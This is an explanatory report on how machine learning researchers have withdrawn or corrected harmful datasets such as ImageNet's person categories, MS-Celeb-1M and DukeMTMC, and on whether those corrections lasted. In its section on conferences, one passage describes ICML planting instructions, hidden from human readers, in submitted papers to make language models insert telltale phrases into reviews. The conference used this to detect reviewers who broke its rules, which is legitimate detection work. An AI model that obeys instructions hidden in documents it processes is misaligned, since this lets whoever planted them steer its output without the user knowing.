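# How well has the machine learning community corrected its own harmful practices?

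## What counts as the field correcting itself, and how can one tell whether a correction lasted?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and face recognition all use it. Since about 2018, its researchers have had to deal with harm from their own practices: photo collections of people who never agreed to appear in them, labels that insult the people they describe, and models that others can use for fraud or surveillance. Researchers have responded by taking datasets offline, withholding models, imposing reporting rules on their own papers and refusing some work. How well those responses worked matters outside research too, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now ask the public to rely on safety promises that go beyond what any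 law requires.

### Datasets, benchmarks, models and weights

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a program learns, such as a million photographs, each with the name of the person in it. A benchmark is a shared test, made up of a dataset and a scoring method, that lets teams compare their programs. A trained model is the program that training produces, which in this example can recognise faces in photographs it has never processed. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted, and they hold what the model learned. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file has the model. A company that releases a model with "open weights" lets anyone download the file and cannot take it back.

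Researchers reuse datasets for years. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs for testing face recognition, came out in 2007. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found 7,732 papers that cited the dataset or something built from it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for this reuse. A new method means little unless researchers can compare it with older ones on the same test. Collecting and labelling data takes time and labour that poorer institutions may not have. A familiar benchmark also gives a paper more legitimacy than an unknown one.

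As a result, much of the field relies on a few datasets, and a flaw in one of them can affect many papers. Koch and colleagues tracked this concentration from 2015 to 2020 with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when the papers on a task use all the available datasets equally and 1 when they all use a single one. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period, though the rise was smaller in language research. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the other language datasets combined. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5%.

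A dataset also spreads through its derivatives. Researchers create these when they crop, relabel or clean the dataset and publish the result, or train a model on it and publish the weights. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of three face and person datasets. Because someone else usually hosts a derivative, it can remain available after the original is taken down.

### Who the community is, and who can refuse

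"The machine learning community" includes university researchers, the laboratories of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, the conferences where both publish, and the platforms where they share files, GitHub (mainly for code) and Hugging Face (for models and datasets). These groups overlap heavily. For example, a non-profit foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), but the conference's listed organisers come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as well as universities (NeurIPS, 2026).

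Conferences matter more in machine learning than in most sciences because researchers publish their main results there rather than in journals. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition). ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575, about a quarter in each case. Careers depend on getting papers accepted, so the conferences are the field's main gatekeepers, meaning bodies that can refuse something researchers want. Platforms are also gatekeepers because they can remove a file, though it may well turn up on another site.

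A conference can use this power harshly. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught and punished reviewers who used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to review papers after agreeing not to. In every submitted paper, the organisers hid from human readers an instruction for language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. They found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke the agreement. ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken it, about 2% of all submissions.

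Conferences apply less pressure on ethics. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should not use a dataset that its makers have taken down, except to audit or criticise it, and the conference reserves the right to reject work that violates the code. But NeurIPS (2026) describes its ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers advise the ordinary programme committee, which makes the decision and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that once a large conference has accepted a flawed paper, it has no editorial board that could remove the paper and no way to compel its authors to withdraw it.

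Machine learning researchers need no licence, so unlike doctors, they can't lose the right to practise for breaking their profession's rules. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that computing's two big professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE, can at most expel a member, who can still work in the field. The ACM opposed licences for software engineers as "premature", according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), and licences for AI engineers were still a law-journal proposal in Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). Something closer to a licence may now exist for models, though not for the people who build them. In August 2026 the US administration reportedly finalised, but did not publish, a framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems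 of the day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls that framework voluntary in name only.

### What counts as a correction

People correct a practice when they, or their own institutions, change it because somebody has judged it harmful. An apology that changes nothing does not count, and neither does a change made for other reasons. For example, Koch and colleagues report that researchers made the Fashion-MNIST dataset because the older MNIST had come to seem overused and too easy, rather than harmful. A correction can also leave the old material available. The Boston house prices dataset, from 1978, is still public so that researchers can reproduce old results and study its social bias, but *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists it as deprecated, meaning that researchers should not use it for anything else.

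Corrections differ in where the push came from. Some start from inside, when the people engaged in a practice act before anyone else makes them, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. Others come from insiders after outside exposure. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, recount how two researchers, Prabhu and Birhane, showed in 2020 that a dataset called Tiny Images contained slurs and many offensive pictures. Its makers took it offline and asked everyone to delete their copies. (The makers of ImageNet, a much more famous image collection, likewise cut many of its categories for people after a public critique.)

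The remaining corrections are those the law forces. In a settlement that Luccioni and colleagues describe, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the photo app Ever had not told its customers how it used their pictures to train face recognition. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models it had built from its users' pictures. Such a case is useful mainly for comparison, since it provides little evidence of what a field does when nobody can compel it to act.

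The boundaries are unclear, partly because the people responsible do not always give their reasons, or give doubtful ones. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, in 2019 and told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues still class the removal as a response to ethical concerns, noting that it came days after the second of two critical reports and that the end of a challenge is not a common reason to remove a dataset.

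MegaFace, another face collection, is harder to classify as self-correction. Its website states that the project had met its goals and that upkeep would be a burden. According to Luccioni and colleagues, that explanation seems to date from shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might break an Illinois privacy law. The motive could be housekeeping, embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, and probably nobody outside the project can tell which. Timing is usually better evidence than the stated motive, but it can mislead too. When *The Verge* wrote about HRT Transgender, a dataset built from YouTube videos, the lead researcher answered that he had stopped giving access three years earlier, which, if true, means that the correction began inside the field and nobody noticed it at the time.

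"Outside" is also ambiguous. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of work on dataset problems, places the critical viewpoint largely outside the prevailing culture of machine learning, but critics outside that culture may still work for large technology companies. Koch and colleagues' critical study appeared at NeurIPS, and two of its four authors worked at Google. Kate Crawford, who with Luccioni and others criticized the silence around MS-Celeb-1M's removal, had a post at Microsoft Research. "Outside exposure" makes most sense as exposure by anyone who wasn't on the team responsible for the practice, whoever their employer is.

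### How far a correction got

A correction can go part of the way and stop there. Five steps mark the distance, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Someone responsible has said publicly that the practice will change | A dated statement |
| Adopted | The maker, company or gatekeeper has changed the thing itself, or its own rules | A dead download link, a rule in force |
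| Complied with | The people whom the change concerns behave differently | Counts of what they do, before and after |
| Effective | The harm has shrunk | A measure of the harm itself |
| Durable | The improvement has held for years, after attention moved on | The same measurements, repeated later |

Suppose a hypothetical dataset, PorchCam, contains 200,000 doorbell-camera pictures of passers-by who never gave consent. About 300 papers a year use it until a newspaper reports the lack of consent. The laboratory that created PorchCam posts a notice that it will withdraw the dataset (announced). It deletes the download, and a conference adds PorchCam to its list of datasets that authors should not use (adopted). Two years later, someone counts 20 papers a year that still use PorchCam or a derivative, down from 300, so most researchers have complied.

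Suppose the other 280 papers have switched to a rival dataset, collected in the same way from different doorbells. Compliance is as good as before, but the correction has almost no effect, because just as many strangers' faces go into recognition programs. If the 280 had switched to pictures of volunteers, the correction would have been effective. To tell whether it lasted, one would have to count again five years later, when the students who read the newspaper story have left.

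One should be most suspicious of the assumption that people comply with a rule once it has been adopted. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes of ethics had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Most of that evidence comes from fields other than AI, but it is a good reason not to count a new rule as a change in conduct.

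Corrections can also skip steps. The makers of a dataset sometimes withdraw it, meaning they stop distributing it, without any announcement. According to Peng and colleagues, a withdrawal can reduce harm by making the data hard to get or by signalling that nobody should use it any more, which gives conferences something to act on. A silent withdrawal sends no clear signal, so it has to work by cutting off access, and that fails if copies are in circulation.

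Compliance can be measured, but nearly every measurement misses some breaches. Peng and colleagues had to read 946 papers to find out who used a dataset, because a paper can cite a dataset without using it. They treat their counts as lower bounds, since they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list and most of their analysis does not cover use outside published research. ICML's hidden phrases also miss breaches. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the phrases are easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers. Their figure of about 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use a language model for some purposes, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use one must have been higher.

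Evidence that a correction reduced harm is even scarcer, because someone has to measure the harm. For a face dataset, that would mean knowing which products were trained on it and whom they identified. For many corrections, the evidence will support at most a verdict of "complied with", or only "adopted".

### Famous cases and missing ones

The corrections researchers have studied are not a random sample. Luccioni and colleagues say that they looked at highly visible and controversial datasets, and that others disappear without such scrutiny. Peng and colleagues chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance-style video from Duke University, because these were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets on their list. It is unclear whether this selection makes corrections look more or less lasting than they usually are. A famous dataset has more copies and derivatives, which should make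 it harder to remove, but its withdrawal also gets more publicity, so more researchers know they should stop using it. An obscure dataset might fall out of use within a year, or stay in use because nobody heard it had been withdrawn.

Harmful practices that nobody challenged are a worse problem, because they leave no record. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from ordinary scientific error. A researcher found that a much-discussed training method had looked good only against a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and he documented the finding only on Twitter. People who might complain about harm face the same discouragement, and those harmed often don't know that they are in the dataset. Luccioni and colleagues observe that researchers audit image collections from the photo site Flickr only ad hoc, although some may break licence terms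 or privacy law.

The known cases can show how far a correction got once a practice had drawn criticism, but not what share of harmful practices the field corrected, because nobody knows the total. A fairer count would start from a list made without regard to which items had caused trouble, and then follow every item on it. Peng and colleagues had the beginnings of such a count for one part of the field. They had a list of 54 face and person recognition datasets and followed three of them.

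## How was ImageNet's list of person categories cut, and did researchers switch to the corrected version?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton and Stanford first presented in 2009. Much of the progress in computer vision came from models trained on it. The name refers to two datasets. The full one has 21,841 categories and is usually called ImageNet-21K. The smaller one, ImageNet-1K, has the 1,000 categories the team picked for a contest held yearly from 2010 to 2017, and is what most researchers mean by "ImageNet".

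Only three of those 1,000 categories are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full dataset had 2,832 categories for people, and many of them were insults. Researchers use the full dataset mainly for pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection before training on a smaller one for a specific task.

### How insults became labels

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that the ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database begun at Princeton in the 1980s that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. The team searched for each noun on several image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results from such searches are accurate, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to click on every picture that matched the noun.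 If enough workers accepted a picture, the team added it to the dataset under that noun.

Workers never had to decide whether a word was a decent thing to call somebody. WordNet contains slurs because they are part of English. In 2009 the team dropped the entries whose definitions included a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but many insults carried no warning. *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen's essay on the politics of training data, describes a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

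Other labels named traits that no photograph can show, such as "debtor". Search engines return pictures for such words anyway, and workers asked whether a picture matches a label tend to say yes. The ImageNet team had required more agreement between workers for difficult words, but there were so many candidate pictures that some mislabelled ones still got through. The search engines also favoured the most distinctive pictures. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, so the search returns people in traditional costume, and a model learns to recognise the costume.

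### Did publicity force the change?

On 17 September 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had already made the labels notorious with an online artwork, ImageNet Roulette, a model trained on the person categories alone. It looked for a face in each photograph that visitors uploaded and returned the closest label, according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019). Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that it labelled an editor at *The Verge* a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of colour reported racist slurs. Roulette showed what the dataset contained, but it was not typical of vision systems, because researchers rarely used the person categories.

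Smithsonian Magazine called the announcement a "reversal", and the timing fits that view. It came ten years after the dataset's debut and five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition on training images in Milan. The team, however, said it had spent the past year looking for and fixing fairness problems, and its statement did not mention the artwork.

The evidence mostly supports the team on when the work began. By Crawford and Paglen's own account, 1.2 million person photographs stopped loading on the ImageNet website in January 2019, eight months before Roulette went viral. The team's September statement already listed 438 offensive categories and 1,155 sensitive ones, the same total of 1,593 as in the paper it presented the following January. The team is unlikely to have designed and completed that review in five days. *Excavating AI* is dated 19 September, two days after the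 statement, but it thanks Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, for feedback or conversations, so the team may well have known that criticism was coming.

Publicity probably affected the date of the announcement and made it harder to back out. Before September, visitors to the website saw only a maintenance notice. Afterwards, there was a public promise that included numbers. The corrected dataset still took another 18 months to appear. *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, a Princeton news article (Sharlach, 2020), had said in February 2020 that it would come "soon". The delay makes it hard to be confident in either story. Insiders started the correction, but nobody can know whether they would have finished it without public attention.

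### From 2,832 categories to 158

The filtering had two rounds. In the first, 12 graduate students from four countries marked each label "safe" or "unsafe". Unsafe labels included words that are offensive in any context, such as slurs, and words that could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as "orphan" or the name of a religion. The students were to mark a label unsafe when in doubt.

In the second round, workers on Mechanical Turk rated the remaining 1,239 labels for "imageability", a psycholinguistic measure of how easily a word brings a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team discarded ratings from workers who did badly on control questions with obvious answers, averaged the remaining ratings for each label, and set the cut-off at 4. "Hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm" (3.77) fell below it, while "cashier" (4.20) and "rock star" (4.86) passed.

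| | Person categories | Images in them |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe, according to 12 graduate students | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not imageable, according to crowd workers | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

The second round cut a larger share of labels than the first, removing 87% of those that reached it. It was also less reliable, because people can vividly picture what a word means even when a photograph can't show it. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is a daughter. Other words scored low just because they were unfamiliar. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues report both problems themselves.

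In their paper, the team proposed deleting only the 1,593 unsafe categories and advising researchers not to train on the non-imageable ones. When the team released the corrected dataset in March 2021, it had deleted both groups, which was more than it had promised in 2019. The number of images fell from 14,197,087 to 13,153,500, and the difference of 1,043,587 equals the number of images in the two groups combined. (The release notice, ImageNet (2021), lists 2,702 deleted categories, but the published totals, 21,841 before and 19,167 after, give 2,674, which matches the paper.) The team did not change the 1,000 contest categories.

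### What the filter missed

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the corrected dataset. Many pictures had more than one label, so they remained under another label when the team deleted a category. Some of the results are harmless, such as a "songstress" who is now only a "singer". Others are worse than before, such as pictures once labelled "cover girl" that now appear under "G-string". About one image remains for every 40 image entries removed. That is a small share, and the team could have avoided it by deleting the pictures rather than the categories.

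A larger gap arose because raters judged the words without looking at the pictures. "Sleeper" passed because it is inoffensive and easy to imagine, but the category includes people photographed asleep on trains and in bed, apparently without knowing it. Luccioni and Crawford also found that "model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic, and that "rapper" contains only Black men. Identifiable children also remain in the dataset, and nobody had asked any of these people for consent.

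Their main objection, which would apply even to a perfectly executed filter, is to "automated essentialism", their term for treating a person's identity as something fixed that a program can read off their appearance. "Stranger" and "grandma" describe a relation to someone who may not be in the picture. "Ex-president" depends on the date. A woman holding a child may be an aunt rather than the mother. A model trained on such categories is trained to assign labels that the photographs can't support, and the people in them have no say in it. Crawford and Paglen had already argued in 2019 that deleting offensive terms could not fix the problem.

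The team had a narrower aim. An image classifier can output only labels it was trained on, so deleting a slur guarantees that no classifier trained on the corrected categories will apply it to anyone. This is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other labels. Yang and colleagues also wrote that "safe" described only the label and did not mean that inferring it from a picture was possible, useful or ethical. They asked whether "bridegroom" and "Queen of England" belonged in the dataset.

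Much of the disagreement is about whether any label for a person describes something visible. The charge of essentialism seems weak for "skier" and "trumpeter", which mostly describe what somebody is doing in the picture, but it is strong for "daughter", which the filter kept. Testing whether the photograph contains evidence for the label, instead of whether the word is easy to picture, would have answered more of the objection. Deleting all 158 remaining categories would have answered nearly all of it and removed about 1% of the images.

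### Which version researchers use

To find out whether anyone had switched to the corrected version, Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in timm, a widely used library of ready-made vision models, and checked which version of the full dataset each was trained on.

| Version of the full dataset | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's internal copy of the 2011 version | 32 |
| Original 2011 version | 24 |
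| Microsoft's internal copy | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, a trimmed version made for faster training | 2 |
| Corrected 2021 version | 1 |

Most of the 65 models are older than the correction, so they could not have used it. Researchers trained 20 of the models after its release, and one of those, MViTv2, used it. The number trained after the release may be 25, because the survey dates the five ConvNeXt models to 2020 but cites a 2022 paper for them. The 20 models belong to only five design families, and models in a family share a training set, so it may be fairer to say that one team in five switched. That is still poor compliance, but five teams are a much smaller sample than 65 models.

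The table also helps to explain why so few switched. ImageNet's website no longer offered the 2011 version, but Google and Microsoft had their own copies, and other sites hosted more. Researchers also keep using old training data, as they do old benchmarks, because they need comparable results. Luccioni and Crawford did not ask the developers for their reasons, so this is a guess, but a parallel case supports it. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 1,000-category dataset's validation images, which researchers use to score their models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Other researchers had published better labels years earlier, but most papers still use the ones from 2012. Since researchers have not switched even to labels that would make their own accuracy figures more meaningful, their reasons for not adopting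 the cleaned-up person categories probably have more to do with habit and comparability than with indifference about slurs.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the old version is still common. *VISReg* (2026), which introduces a training method, used 14.2 million images, the total from before the correction. A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), describes the dataset as having 14.2 million images and 21,800 classes. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) refers to 22,000 classes. Some of these figures may not reflect the version actually used, since researchers often copy dataset descriptions from earlier papers.

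There are exceptions. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) names the corrected version and gives its exact totals. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) used a trimmed version with 10,450 classes, fewer than the 11,221 in the one Luccioni and Crawford describe, possibly because it was made from the corrected data. But *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have not universally adopted any of the processed versions. These few papers are no substitute for a count like Luccioni and Crawford's, but they show that the corrected version has users and has not displaced the old one.

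Researchers also still use the old data indirectly, through older models trained on it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test of how classifiers handle unfamiliar images, includes seven pretrained models from families that Luccioni and Crawford trace to uncorrected versions of ImageNet. Researchers can run that test without a copy of the 2011 dataset because the models' weights already reflect it.

### Blurring the faces

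The 1,000-category dataset has a different problem in that some of its images show bystanders. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021), members of the same team ran Amazon's face detector over 1,431,093 images and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. In categories such as "volleyball" and "military uniform", more than 90% of the images contained faces.

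The researchers then trained a range of standard models on three versions of the dataset: the original, one with blurred faces and one with grey boxes over them. For most purposes, hiding faces to protect bystanders made little difference to performance. Blurring reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points and the boxes by 0.3 to 1.0. Models pretrained on the altered pictures also did about as well as those pretrained on the originals on four further tasks, including recognising attributes of faces. VentureBeat reported larger losses for objects that people hold or wear close to the face, such as harmonicas and masks.

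How much the blurring protected the people in the images is less certain. The study warns that it doesn't guarantee privacy, because people may still be recognizable from their clothing or height. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) later showed that attackers can reverse Gaussian blurring, the standard method, as it is usually implemented. ImageNet's team used a variant of that method. Coarse pixelation protected privacy better in the 2025 tests, so a more private version of the dataset looks feasible.

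The blurred version also led to a dispute over credit. Prabhu and Birhane, the critics of Tiny Images (which also took its labels from WordNet), had suggested blurring the faces in ImageNet. In 2021, they complained that the ImageNet team had used critics' ideas without citing them. Russakovsky promised a citation, and the published paper includes one.

In 2021 the team told VentureBeat that it planned to replace the original pictures with the blurred ones. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found the blurred version on the website alongside the original.

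### How far the correction got

On the five-step scale, the cut in person categories reached "announced" in September 2019 and "adopted" in March 2021. It did not reach "complied with", at least among the models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey, and the scattered evidence since then does not change that. Face blurring only partly reached "adopted", because the team added a blurred version without removing the original.

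Low compliance does not settle whether the cut reduced harm. After pretraining, researchers commonly replace the part of the model that assigns the original labels with one trained for their own task, as *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads* did. A model pretrained on the 2011 version can then no longer label anyone a "loser", though its other weights may retain traces of what it learned from that label. Insults are most likely when someone uses the original labels directly, as Roulette did, and Luccioni and Crawford say they cannot know how many commercial systems were built on the dataset. The people in the photographs are harmed when their pictures circulate under those labels, and every surviving copy of the 2011 version continues that harm.

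## Do datasets withdrawn by their makers go out of use?

ImageNet's team deleted part of its dataset and kept distributing the rest, while the makers of several other datasets withdrew theirs entirely. Researchers have counted the use of two of the withdrawn datasets, and both stayed in use. Hundreds of papers relied on the data in the year after withdrawal, and some researchers still rely on it in 2026.

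### Who exposed the datasets, and what the makers said

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to train face recognition. It held about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. Microsoft called them celebrities, but Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, found that many were journalists, academics or activists who had to be visible online for their work. Some, such as the film-maker Laura Poitras, were critics of face recognition. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, whose project traced the use of such datasets, also found that the surveillance company SenseTime and researchers at a Chinese military university had used the photographs.

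The *Financial Times* reported these findings in April 2019, and Microsoft took the dataset down the same month. The company gave two explanations, neither of which mentions privacy: it said that the research challenge was over and, according to Fortune (2019), told the newspaper that a former employee had run the site.

The same investigation led to the withdrawal of DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people walking around Duke University's campus. Researchers had filmed the videos to test programs that follow people from one camera to the next. The university found that the researchers had departed from its ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors rather than indoors and by publishing the data without protections. One researcher apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website simply stopped working.

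Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace by collecting 4.75 million faces from photographs on Flickr. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) shows that 69% of the photographs carried licences that prohibited commercial use. *The New York Times* obtained records of who had asked to download the dataset, including Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. When MegaFace's makers withdrew it, they posted a notice that gave only administrative reasons.

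The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, at MIT, were much more open. They had built their collection of 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet. In *Large datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) showed the slurs among the resulting labels. *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), a press release from the Irish research funder SFI, credits their study with the withdrawal, but they write in a footnote that the withdrawal followed press coverage of a draft.

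MIT's team apologised and, according to Biometric Update, explained that the pictures were so numerous and so small that checking them by hand might not find the offensive ones. The team promised never to put the dataset back online and asked researchers to "refrain from using it in future and also delete any existing copies". None of the other three teams made such a request.

### Hundreds of papers a year

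Peng and colleagues studied what happened after MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn. They listed every derivative of the two datasets they could find, used the research search engine Semantic Scholar to collect papers that cited either dataset or a derivative, and drew a random sample of about 20%, spread across the years of publication. Peng read 946 papers, of which 276 came from the search for MS-Celeb-1M and 275 from the search for DukeMTMC. Nearly all the others cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its makers never withdrew.

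Both withdrawals happened in April 2019. The table shows the uses that Peng found in papers published in 2020.

| What the 2020 papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| A model already trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Estimated total (sample × 5) | 270 | 365 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so multiplying by five gives a rough total. Sampling error could shift each estimate by about 70 in either direction. The true figures are probably higher, both because the list of derivatives was incomplete and because the team ran its search in December 2020, before Semantic Scholar had indexed all of that year's papers. When the team repeated the search the following August, it found that the first had missed about 8% of the 2020 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 3% for DukeMTMC.

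A paper from 2020 does not prove that its authors ignored the withdrawal, since they may have started the work before April 2019 or never heard that the dataset had been withdrawn. But reviewers could have objected, and often they did not. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had earlier counted at least 135 papers published after the takedown that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives. Some appeared at CVPR and other leading conferences.

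Withdrawing a dataset may also reduce its use when the files actually become unavailable. Peng and colleagues could not find the original Duke videos online, and only 1 of the 14 uses of them in the sample dates from 2020. DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative made of cropped pictures, was still available, and 63 of its 142 uses in the sample date from 2020. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available on file-sharing sites, and 11 of its 41 uses date from 2020. These numbers are small, and researchers may have preferred the cropped Duke pictures because they suited their work better. Still, we would expect this pattern if researchers used whatever they could download, whether or not its makers had withdrawn it.

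### How the data stayed in circulation

MS-Celeb-1M was back online within two months of Microsoft withdrawing it. Harvey records that by 10 June 2019 people had downloaded it 44 times from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and that computers in at least nine countries were sharing it. That October, a face recognition contest at ICCV, one of the main computer vision conferences, offered a 25-gigabyte download of faces cropped from the dataset. Imperial College London and a Chinese group called InsightFace organised the contest, and Huawei provided prize money. A month later, researchers at Microsoft itself posted a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version of it.

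Some people who looked for copies knew about the controversy. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts in which people asked where to get the two datasets after their withdrawal, and two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations.

Derivatives are a bigger problem than exact copies because they take little work to make and can be more useful than the original. To create DukeMTMC-ReID, its makers seem to have automatically cropped images of people from the videos, using labels the Duke team had already supplied. The result suited a different task, person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. Critics object to this research because of its use in surveillance. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made a new application possible.

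As with ImageNet, researchers can use a model pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M without having the photographs. Nearly half of the dataset's uses in 2020 were of this kind. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered such models, and 20 of the repositories were still available when they checked.

Licences might have stopped some of this. Microsoft's allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but 18 of the 21 repositories offered their models under licences that permitted commercial use. It is unclear whether licences on data bind models trained on that data. One participant in an online discussion wrote that nearly everyone assumes they do not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". This evidence is anecdotal, drawn from 14 forum discussions, but it is consistent with how the repositories licensed their models.

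Microsoft's withdrawal made matters worse in one respect, because taking down the website also removed the licence. Newcomers who found a copy elsewhere then had no easy way to learn that they were not supposed to share it. DukeMTMC's licence explicitly let others share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, so it gave the dataset's makers no grounds for recalling most of the derivatives.

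### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Peng's count stops in 2020. The evidence since then consists of individual papers, which can show that researchers still use the data but not how many do.

In face recognition, the most visible example of continued use is MS1MV3, a cleaned-up derivative of the withdrawn dataset MS-Celeb-1M. *ExpFace* (2025), which proposes a new training method, used MS1MV3 for training and MegaFace, which was also withdrawn, for testing. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) also trained on MS1MV3 and described it as a refined version of MS-Celeb-1M. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of flaws in how researchers test face recognition, used a ready-made model trained on MS1MV3.

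"Cleaned" here means that someone removed wrong or duplicate pictures, but not the people who had never agreed to be included. These papers report that MS1MV3 has between 5.1 and 5.8 million images, roughly half the original number. It still covers 91,000 to 93,000 people, so it includes nearly everyone in Microsoft's collection.

DukeMTMC also remains in use. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) names it as one of the two most used datasets in the works it covers. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) tested its system on DukeMTMC-ReID and called the dataset widely used. But researchers can evidently manage without it. *ANFI* (2026) used five datasets for the same kind of work, none of them from Duke. It gives no reason for this choice, which may have nothing to do with ethics.

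Both withdrawals reached "adopted" on the five-step scale, but no further. Researchers who published in 2020 might have begun their work before the withdrawal, but that excuse can't apply to papers from 2026.

Even full compliance might not have reduced the harm. *Alpha Divergence Losses* also trained on WebFace42M, a newer dataset of 42 million images of 2 million people. A researcher who switched from MS1MV3 to WebFace42M would comply with Microsoft's withdrawal but train on the faces of about 20 times as many people. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) argues for using computer-generated faces instead, which would come closer to solving the problem. It also notes that most of the best-known face datasets are no longer available from their original sources but that other sites often redistribute them.

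### LAION-5B: a withdrawal with a replacement

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, handled its withdrawal much more thoroughly. Its dataset LAION-5B listed 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, for training models that connect images and text. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child abuse. LAION took the dataset down that day and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the report from a journalist only a day before publication, although the researchers had known about the links for weeks or months.

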